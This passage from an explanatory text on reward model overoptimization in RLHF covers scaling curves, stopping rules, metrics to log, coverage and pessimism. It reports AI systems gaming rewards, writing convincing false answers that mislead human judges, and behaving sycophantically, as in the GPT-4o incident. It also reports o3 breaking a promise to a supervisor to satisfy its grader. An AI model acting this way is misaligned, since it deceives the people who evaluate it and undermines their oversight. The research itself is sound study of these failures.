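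The reward model's parameters are the same in every column. Its accuracy falls from 99.6% to 0.4% because the policy's answers change. Its accuracy on the supervised model's answers would stay at 99.6%.

The damage comes suddenly because the effect of a scoring error grows exponentially as β falls. C scores 2 points more than B, which multiplies the odds of C against B by e^(2/β). That factor is about 7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and 2,981 at β = 0.25. The supervised model is 399 times as likely to write B as C, so C becomes more likely than B only when the factor exceeds 399. In a real run, training for more updates has broadly the same effect as lowering β.

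### What people thought of overoptimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect with human judges. They used PPO to train policies at a range of KL penalties against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, fitted to about 47,000 comparisons. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones, and the researchers checked the reward model's predictions against those judgments.

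Policies optimized lightly against the reward model wrote better summaries than the supervised model. With further optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

Small reductions in the penalty coefficient β moved the policy much further from the supervised model. With this reward model, the policy was 3.8 nats away at a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19 nats at 0.05. The most heavily optimized policy with published samples was 250 nats away. For a 48-token summary, that distance means each token was, on average, about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. The model-written summaries in the reward model's training data came from supervised models or from policies within about 3 nats of one.

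One of the posts came from a tenant whose landlord had left a fridge broken for a month. The 250-nat policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest mentions damage to the lease "both financially and relationally", includes swearing about the landlord's behavior and ends "pls halp". The same phrase about a compromise offer appears in the summaries of two other posts, one about a roommate's rent and one about a colleague who watches Netflix all day. The researchers noted that the summaries still convey the rough gist. Many posts in the dataset asked for advice about a conflict, so the policy may have been exaggerating features associated with good summaries in the comparisons.

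A fixed formula has the same weakness. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, to pick the best of N summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

The experiment covers one task and one reward model, so 19 or 250 nats can't serve as thresholds for other projects. But it used human judges, unlike most later research on overoptimization.

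### Measuring the curve with a simulated labeler

Measuring precisely how the true reward rises and falls takes more human judgments than most projects can afford. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced the human labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers held out 10% of the labels and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, without a KL penalty in most runs, and tracked the gold score.

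If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a describes the initial improvement and b describes how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel it out. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

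Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. With made-up values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, a reinforcement learning run would peak at 55 nats and lose all its gain by 403 nats. If b were 0.15 instead, the peak would be at 403 nats. A small error in constants fitted to the early part of a run can put the predicted peak far from the real one.

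The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method may be wrong for the other. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

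Gao and colleagues also varied the size of each component:

- **Reward model.** Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all sizes.
- **Comparisons.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.
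- **Policy.** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started from a higher level. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In these runs, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

All these models, including the gold model, belonged to the GPT-3 family. A proxy may therefore share some of the gold model's mistakes, which wouldn't show up as errors in the experiment.

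### What later work confirmed and changed

The basic pattern has held up. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, but the true reward improves only for a while and then often declines. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used openly available models: a 410-million-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter simulated labeler. After a single round of comparisons, the true reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative.

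Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to direct preference training, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, did about as well, so these data support a rise and fall in true reward but don't establish the exact formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin before training completes one pass over the data.

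Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, which limits how good an answer the policy can reliably pick. A policy that may move only K nats faces a separate limit of σ√(2K). If all the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, the two limits combine into

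gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

Moving farther than about log M therefore brings no further guaranteed gain, and the policy may start to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then fitted proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to those labels. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons (R² of 0.95 to 0.99). A straight line in M fitted poorly, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4.

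For a dataset of 65,000 comparisons, log M is about 11 nats. This figure can't serve as a KL budget for a PPO run, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy or using human labels. Their theory also leaves out most of a reward model's ability to generalize from one answer to similar ones.

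### Mistakes on unfamiliar answers

True reward can fall for several reasons, and a team can distinguish some of them by showing people the policy's highest-scoring answers. If the original labelers dislike these answers, the reward model has predicted their preferences incorrectly. If the labelers approve but experts with more time find the answers wrong, the labelers are mistaken, and the reward model may be reproducing their judgments accurately.

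The reward model mispredicted its labelers' preferences in the case of the summaries that ended in "pls halp". The same very probably happened with the sentences without spaces in the summarization runs of Huang and colleagues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which a reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

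*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects a spurious feature. While quality and the feature are correlated, the reward model predicts people's choices well. Once they are no longer correlated, training moves probability toward low-quality answers that have a lot of the feature. In the paper's simple example, RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive during training.

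Fresh labels can correct this kind of mistake, because labelers see the new answers and reject them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score is b × d × log k higher than with a single round. They assumed, but did not test, that a and b stay the same from round to round.

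Wolf and colleagues ran several rounds. In each, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and their simulated labeler compared the new answers. In the best version, they fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed with each round, but the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

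These results favor fresh labels partly because of the setup. A simulated labeler defines the true reward, so its labels can't be wrong, and every failure in such experiments comes from a reward model not matching its labeler. Gao and colleagues noted that overoptimization can also come from a gap between labels and what people really want, which their experiment could not capture. Their example was a simulated robot hand from Christiano and colleagues that had learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

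### Mistakes learned from the labelers

A reward model that predicts its labelers perfectly also rewards whatever fools them, as the copied summaries of Ziegler and colleagues showed.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. A reward model fitted to human judgments scored the result. In the second, the model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for this task, so they imitated how people check code and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

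Forty-five people then judged the models' output from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments on similar questions | 6.0 | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
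| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 18.3 points more after than before |

In all three cases, the share of correct answers barely changed. With the reward model for similar questions, people's error rate in judging the answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

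The experiment shows that human approval can rise after RLHF without any real improvement, so a team that relies on quick human ratings to detect overoptimization may miss it. The experiment doesn't prove that the reward models had copied their labelers' mistakes, because the people who judged similar questions for the first reward model had no time limit and might not have accepted the answers that fooled hurried evaluators.

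Flattery and length can mislead in the same way. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. Stiennon and colleagues' policies learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the supervised model. But after correction for length, labelers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

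Answers can also grow longer because the reward model itself favors length. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) uses longer answers as an example of how the policy moves away from the comparison data during RLHF. Correcting for length does not fully solve the problem in either case. In the study of direct preference training, a length correction did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

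Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't fix the labelers' mistakes and may reinforce them. Better labels can help, such as those from experts, people with more time, or people who can run the code and check the sources. A team can collect such labels before an offline run or during an online one.

### Policies that aim at the grader

A capable model may also learn that a grader is scoring its answers and adjust its behavior to what the grader is likely to reward. Gao and colleagues thought that future policies might actively manipulate their reward models. They considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold if it happened.

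*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests OpenAI's o3 reasoning model for a related tendency. In the paper's terms, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it has learned about its grader's preferences. Ordinary tests can't reveal this when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way.

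The researchers trained two copies of the same version of o3 on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies were given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from late in o3's reinforcement learning, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With a version from earlier in the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers also rose on average during the run.

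The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so it differs considerably from offline RLHF on human comparisons. Højmark and colleagues count reward models among the graders a policy might optimize for, but their results don't show that training against a frozen reward model produces the same tendency.

Fresh labels are least promising when the policy correctly predicts what its grader will reward. The usual fix for a policy that has learned the wrong goal is to add training cases in which pursuing that goal earns a low reward. But such a policy will score well on the new cases too, so there is nothing to penalize. Labelers who catch a bad answer can lower its reward, but the policy may learn only that this grader dislikes such answers in this setting, and may behave differently where it expects no one to check.

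## Deciding when to stop and judging the result

Before training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fixed the length of each run at 256,000 episodes. Any such number is a guess about where the true reward will peak. The peak depends on how fast the policy drifts, which varies with the learning rate, the batch size, β and the spread of the reward model's scores. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so chance affects the drift too.

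The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted gives a sense of what a wrong guess costs. Without a KL penalty, the square root of the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If x is the number of updates divided by the number at the peak, their formula for reinforcement learning reduces to

share of the peak gain = x(1 − log x)

A run that stops at half the ideal number of updates keeps 85% of the gain. A run twice the ideal length keeps 61%, and one 2.7 times the ideal length keeps nothing. Stopping early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping late by the same factor. A KL penalty slows the drift, so these percentages are only a rough guide for most real runs.

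The proxy reward doesn't reveal when the true reward peaks, because training keeps raising the proxy afterward. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, a trend that gives no sign of where the answers stop improving.

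A reward model can still help choose between models that haven't been trained against it. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to select the supervised models, and found that its scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss. The scores become less trustworthy once a policy has been trained to raise them.

### Stopping rules

A preset count is easy to budget for, but it treats all runs alike. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated a computing cluster that many teams share. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept improving. The researchers compared several rules:

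| Rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every run at 50% or 65% of its length | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop after two drops in a row in an outside evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The training loss was a poor guide because it leveled off at about the same point in both kinds of run. The researchers trained no language models, so the results depend on the curves and noise they assumed, and human votes can be much noisier. Even if a policy's quality isn't changing, three equally noisy measurements come out in falling order one time in six. The two-drop rule therefore needs enough judgments at each checkpoint to keep noise from triggering it.

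A KL budget ends the run when the policy reaches a set KL divergence from the supervised model. It needs no judgments, because the training program already computes the probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues similarly adjusted β to hold the divergence at 6 nats for vivid story continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. A team has to find its own number, for instance by having people judge the checkpoints of a pilot run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for two sizes of policy, so a pilot with a smaller policy may give a usable budget for a larger one, provided the reward model and the algorithm stay the same.

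KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether it has improved. Gao and colleagues pointed out that some changes raise the divergence without affecting either the learned or the true reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially. A team can allow for this by setting a low KL limit, but caution has a downside. The early-stopping algorithm in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is deliberately pessimistic about when to stop, so it gives up some true reward.

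Saving checkpoints lets a team choose the stopping point after the run is over. In the offline baseline that Asghari and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind, the program saved the parameters every 160 updates, which produced about 20 checkpoints over the run's 3,125 updates. Each checkpoint and the starting model answered 1,000 test prompts, and an evaluator estimated how likely a person would be to prefer the checkpoint's answer. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest average and measured its final win rate on another 1,000 prompts. The second set matters because the best of 20 noisy results is probably partly due to luck.

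This rule needs preference judgments beyond the training data, about 20,000 of them here. Asghari and colleagues got theirs from a simulated human, a large reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Human judgments would cost about $26,000 at the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, or $6,500 for judging five checkpoints instead of 20. The simulated human had also labeled the training data, so choosing a checkpoint by its judgments could not reveal errors in its preferences.

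Bai and colleagues tried a cheaper substitute for human judges. They split their comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but the second model later gave lower scores, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit the first. The researchers warned that the two models may share weaknesses, in which case both scores would rise together. The method also halves the data for training each reward model, which lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point, according to Stiennon and colleagues' estimate for summarization.

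Public benchmarks can also signal when to stop. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports ending PPO training if scores on any of several benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and programming, began to fall. This protects existing skills, but it can't detect a policy that has become more flattering or long-winded.

### What to log

Five measurements cover most of what can go wrong, and the first four need no new human judgments.

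- **Proxy reward.** The reward model's score and the KL penalty should appear as separate curves. A score that never rises points to a bug or to a reward model that barely distinguishes the policy's answers. A sudden jump suggests that the policy has found something the reward model overrates.
- **KL divergence.** This should start at zero and grow smoothly. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that researchers follow it closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.
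- **Answer length.** Some growth is normal. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), answers ended up longer than the supervised model's even when the researchers penalized length or strengthened the KL penalty. Growth that brings no increase in the human win rate suggests padding.
- **Diversity.** One measure is entropy, the average uncertainty in the policy's choice of the next token. Bai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning typically lowers it considerably, so a gradual fall is no cause for alarm. A sharp fall suggests that the policy is giving many prompts the same kind of answer.
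- **Human win rate.** People compare the policy's answers with the supervised model's. The rate should rise from 50%, and a clear decline is the most direct sign of overoptimization.

Some evidence suggests that answer length, KL divergence and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, give useful warnings. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) followed a 7-billion-parameter policy that learned to get unusually high scores by repeating certain patterns. Neither the reward nor the training loss revealed the problem, but the other three measures all changed markedly when the reward model's scores diverged from human judgments. The researchers could spot serious failures this way but found it hard to tell which of two similar models was better.

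Average scores can also hide a problem with one kind of prompt. Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The team compared the policy's scores with those in the comparison data, separately for two kinds of prompt. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the policy scored near the top of the range in the data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On ordinary requests for help, its scores were still well within the range. It had trained too long on the first kind of prompt and probably not long enough on the second, so no single stopping point would have suited both. The team partly fixed this by including a larger share of ordinary requests in training.

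### Reading an invented run

The numbers in this table are invented for a run with a β of 0.02, in which people judge 500 pairs of answers at each checkpoint. "Distinct openings" is the number of different five-word beginnings among 100 answers. The predicted win rate is σ(proxy reward), with the supervised model's average score set to zero. It is approximate because the lead over the supervised model would vary from prompt to prompt.

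| Updates | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | Length (tokens) | Distinct openings | Predicted win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 60 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 | 64 | 88 | 62% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 4 | 72 | 85 | 71% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 15 | 85 | 78 | 83% | 69% |
| 3,000 | 2.2 | 32 | 110 | 55 | 90% | 66% |
| 4,000 | 3.1 | 75 | 190 | 20 | 96% | 47% |

At update 0, the policy and the supervised model are identical, so a KL divergence above zero or a win rate far from 50% would mean a fault in the program or in how the answers are presented to the raters.

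By update 500, people prefer the policy's outputs four percentage points less often than the reward model predicts. This gap is within the margin of error for 500 judgments, so there is no reason to intervene.

At update 1,000, the answers are 20% longer than at the start, and the win rate is still rising. Someone should read a few dozen answers to see whether the extra text is useful.

At update 2,000, the human win rate is at its highest, but the reward model's prediction exceeds it by 14 points, twice the gap at update 1,000. The overestimate grew before the human win rate showed any decline.

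At update 3,000, the win rate is three points lower. Each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the votes alone can't show which checkpoint is better. The earlier one looks better in the other columns. By update 3,000, answers are another 29% longer and the number of distinct openings has dropped from 78 to 55, which suggests that the policy is becoming formulaic.

At update 4,000, people no longer prefer the policy to the supervised model. Yet even the quantity that PPO maximizes, the reward after the KL penalty, is still rising. It is 3.1 − 0.02 × 75 = 1.60, up from 1.56 at update 3,000. If a team had decided in advance to run 4,000 updates and kept only the final parameters, it would be left with a policy that people don't prefer to the supervised model. If it had saved checkpoints, it could go back to the policy from update 2,000.

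### A sign error overnight

Some failures have nothing to do with drift. While training a policy to continue stories in a positive tone, Ziegler and colleagues reorganized their code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was a policy that in practice maximized

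−r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Training pushed the policy toward the lowest-scoring text that still resembled natural language. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the story had an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

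KL divergence would probably have looked normal throughout. The reward curve would have helped only if the program recorded the reward model's score before the faulty code reversed it, because that curve would have fallen from the start. A curve recorded after the reversal would have risen, as in a successful run.

A test before training would have been the surest protection. The team could have run a few pairs in which one continuation was clearly better through the training program's own code and checked that the better one got the higher reward. Reading a handful of samples after the first few iterations would also have exposed the error.

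Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord that would let any labeler halt a training run that was going wrong. This works when labelers see the policy's answers during training. In offline RLHF, labelers finish their work before training starts, so the team has to have someone read samples at set times, or have the program pause automatically when a content filter flags too many answers.

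### How OpenAI judged InstructGPT

After training, Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers compared the answers, rated each from 1 to 7, and marked specific faults, such as ignoring a length limit in the instruction.

Human labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. Since GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, the researchers also tested it with a prompt containing worked examples. Two of them spent an hour each writing candidate prompts, and they used the one that scored highest under the reward model. Labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 with this prompt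 71% of the time (±4 points).

These comparisons measure the effect of the whole pipeline, including the human-written example answers. The 175-billion-parameter supervised model is a better baseline for judging the last two steps, and InstructGPT won against it 73.4 ± 2% of the time.

Labelers also checked for invented content in tasks such as summarization, where an answer should use only information from the prompt. They found it in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request it produced no fewer.

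Bias hardly changed. CrowS-Pairs, one of the tests, measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two sentences that differ in the group they refer to. A score of 1 means no preference. The largest InstructGPT scored 0.413 and GPT-3 0.410. An instruction to be respectful and unbiased lowered InstructGPT's score to 0.243 and GPT-3's to 0.362, so by this measure it made both more biased. The researchers noted that InstructGPT seemed to become more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype.

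The labelers' high preference rates are weaker evidence of quality than they appear. Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it, because the model may do well only by having learned their quirks. This is less of a worry for InstructGPT because the second group of labelers produced no training data, but both groups may make the same errors, such as trusting a confident answer they have no time to check.

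The test prompts favored InstructGPT because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar. In both cases, the labelers couldn't see how the customer would use the answer.

Rare faults are harder to measure with this design. Most of the other problems that labelers marked, such as violent content and harmful advice, were too rare to show significant differences between models. If a fault appears in none of 1,000 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million answers. Finding such faults takes prompts written to provoke them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests alongside held-out human judgments.

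Comparing finished models also can't show whether training stopped at the right time. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but a policy from halfway through the run might have done better or worse.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

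The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI described this as an early assessment, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

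Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. But the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

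OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

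The main training loop resembled offline RLHF. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote answers, and OpenAI scored them with reward signals and updated the model to make highly rated answers more likely. But OpenAI combined signals from many sources, and thumbs-up ratings are users' ratings of single answers, not comparisons by paid labelers. OpenAI had also released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it did not say whether the reward signals stayed fixed during each training run. There is also no evidence that the model had simply trained for too long. If the reward itself favored flattery, stopping earlier would have reduced the problem without removing its cause.

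The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would likely do well in that trial. An offline team runs the same risk if it picks its final checkpoint using judgments from its original labelers under the original instructions. OpenAI said afterward that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a release over concerns about behavior even when the trial results looked good.

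## Keeping the policy where the reward model can be trusted

Overoptimization could happen because the comparisons contain too little information about the policy's new answers, in which case only new labels would help. Or the usual methods could be making poor use of the comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the methods are at least partly the cause, because in theory other methods can do better with the same data. A team that can't get new labels may therefore still be able to reduce overoptimization by changing its method.

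### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the comparison data represents the answers that a policy gives. If the supervised model wrote the compared answers, the coverage of an answer depends on the ratio of the policy's probability to the supervised model's:

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

At a ratio of 100, the policy writes the answer 100 times as often as the supervised model did. An error in that answer's score had little effect when the reward model was fitted, but it now counts 100 times as much.

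Let e(y) be the error in the score of answer y, and C the largest ratio for any answer. The average squared error over the policy's answers is then

Σ π(y) e(y)² = Σ π₀(y) × (π(y) / π₀(y)) × e(y)² ≤ C × Σ π₀(y) e(y)²

The last sum is the average squared error on the supervised model's answers, which fitting keeps small. In the earlier example with three answers, the reward model overrated answer C by 4 points and made no other mistakes, so this average was 0.001 × 16 = 0.016. At β = 0.25, the policy wrote C about 879 times as often as the supervised model did, so the average squared error on the policy's answers was about 14.

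*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this to bound how far the finished policy falls short of the best one. The gap is at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error on the supervised model's answers. C is outside the square root because the proof compares pairs of answers, so the ratio enters twice. If ε is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, halving the bound requires four times as many labels, while halving C achieves the same reduction without additional labels.

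The size of C depends on which policies the data has to cover. Suppose an answer has 60 tokens and the supervised model gives each token a probability of 0.5. The model would write this answer about once in 10¹⁸ samples, so a policy that always wrote it would have a ratio of about 10¹⁸. Covering every possible policy is unrealistic for language, but direct preference training needs this global coverage. Song and colleagues prove that without it, DPO can learn accurate rewards for the answers in the data and still end up at an unlimited KL divergence from the supervised model. DPO applies its penalty only to answers in the data, so it can move probability to answers outside the data without being penalized.

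RLHF computes the KL penalty on answers the policy has just written, so its data needs to cover only policies near the supervised model. If all scores lie between −R and R, the finished policy's KL divergence from the supervised model can't exceed 2R/β. This limit is loose in practice. With R = 1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it is 100 nats, and the two failed summarization runs described earlier ended below that, at about 50 and 85 nats.

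Song and colleagues found evidence that sampling helps even without labels. They added a KL penalty on freshly sampled, unlabeled answers to DPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

### Pessimism

The standard theoretical remedy for a fixed dataset is pessimism, which means scoring an answer by a lower bound on its reward instead of the best estimate. In the three-answer example, the comparisons rarely include C, so its score of 3 might have a margin of error of 4 and a lower bound of −1. Most comparisons include the good answer, B, so its score of 1 might have a margin of 0.1 and a lower bound of 0.9. A policy that maximizes the lower bound chooses B.

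Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. They consider every set of weights that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and score a policy by the lowest average reward, relative to a reference point, that any of these sets gives it.

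They also construct a problem with four possible answers where pessimism is essential. A policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 points on average, no matter how many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

Pessimism also reduces how much the data has to cover:

| Method | Answers the data must cover for a guarantee |
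|---|---|
| DPO | Those of every possible policy |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | Those of every policy within the KL limit |
| Pessimistic methods | Those of one good policy |

According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues, a pessimistic method does about as well as any policy the data covers well, and never much worse than the supervised model. But Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a practical substitute.

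### Limits of the KL penalty

The KL penalty takes little compute, since the supervised model only has to process each answer once, and it prevents the worst failures. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts and had a larger language model compare the results with human-written summaries. PPO won 40.2% of the comparisons with the penalty and 7.2% without it, while the supervised model won 25.6%.

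The penalty is a weak form of pessimism, though, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If the policy makes C 879 times as likely, the log ratio is 6.8 nats, so at β = 0.25 the penalty takes 1.7 points off a score that is 4 points too high.

The KL divergence is also an average, so it can hide extreme behavior in a small share of answers. A policy could stay within 10 nats of the supervised model and still give, 1% of the time, an answer that has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the supervised model.

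Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show when this becomes disastrous. They treat the reward model's score as the true quality plus an error, and ask how quickly scores become rarer as they get larger. The drop is at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and slower than that in a heavy-tailed one.

Suppose a policy copies the supervised model except that it raises the share of answers scoring above some threshold t to 10/t. These answers add at least about 10 points to the average score. The KL cost depends on how rare they were to begin with:

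| Threshold t | Policy's share of answers above t | KL cost if the original share is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL cost if the original share is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
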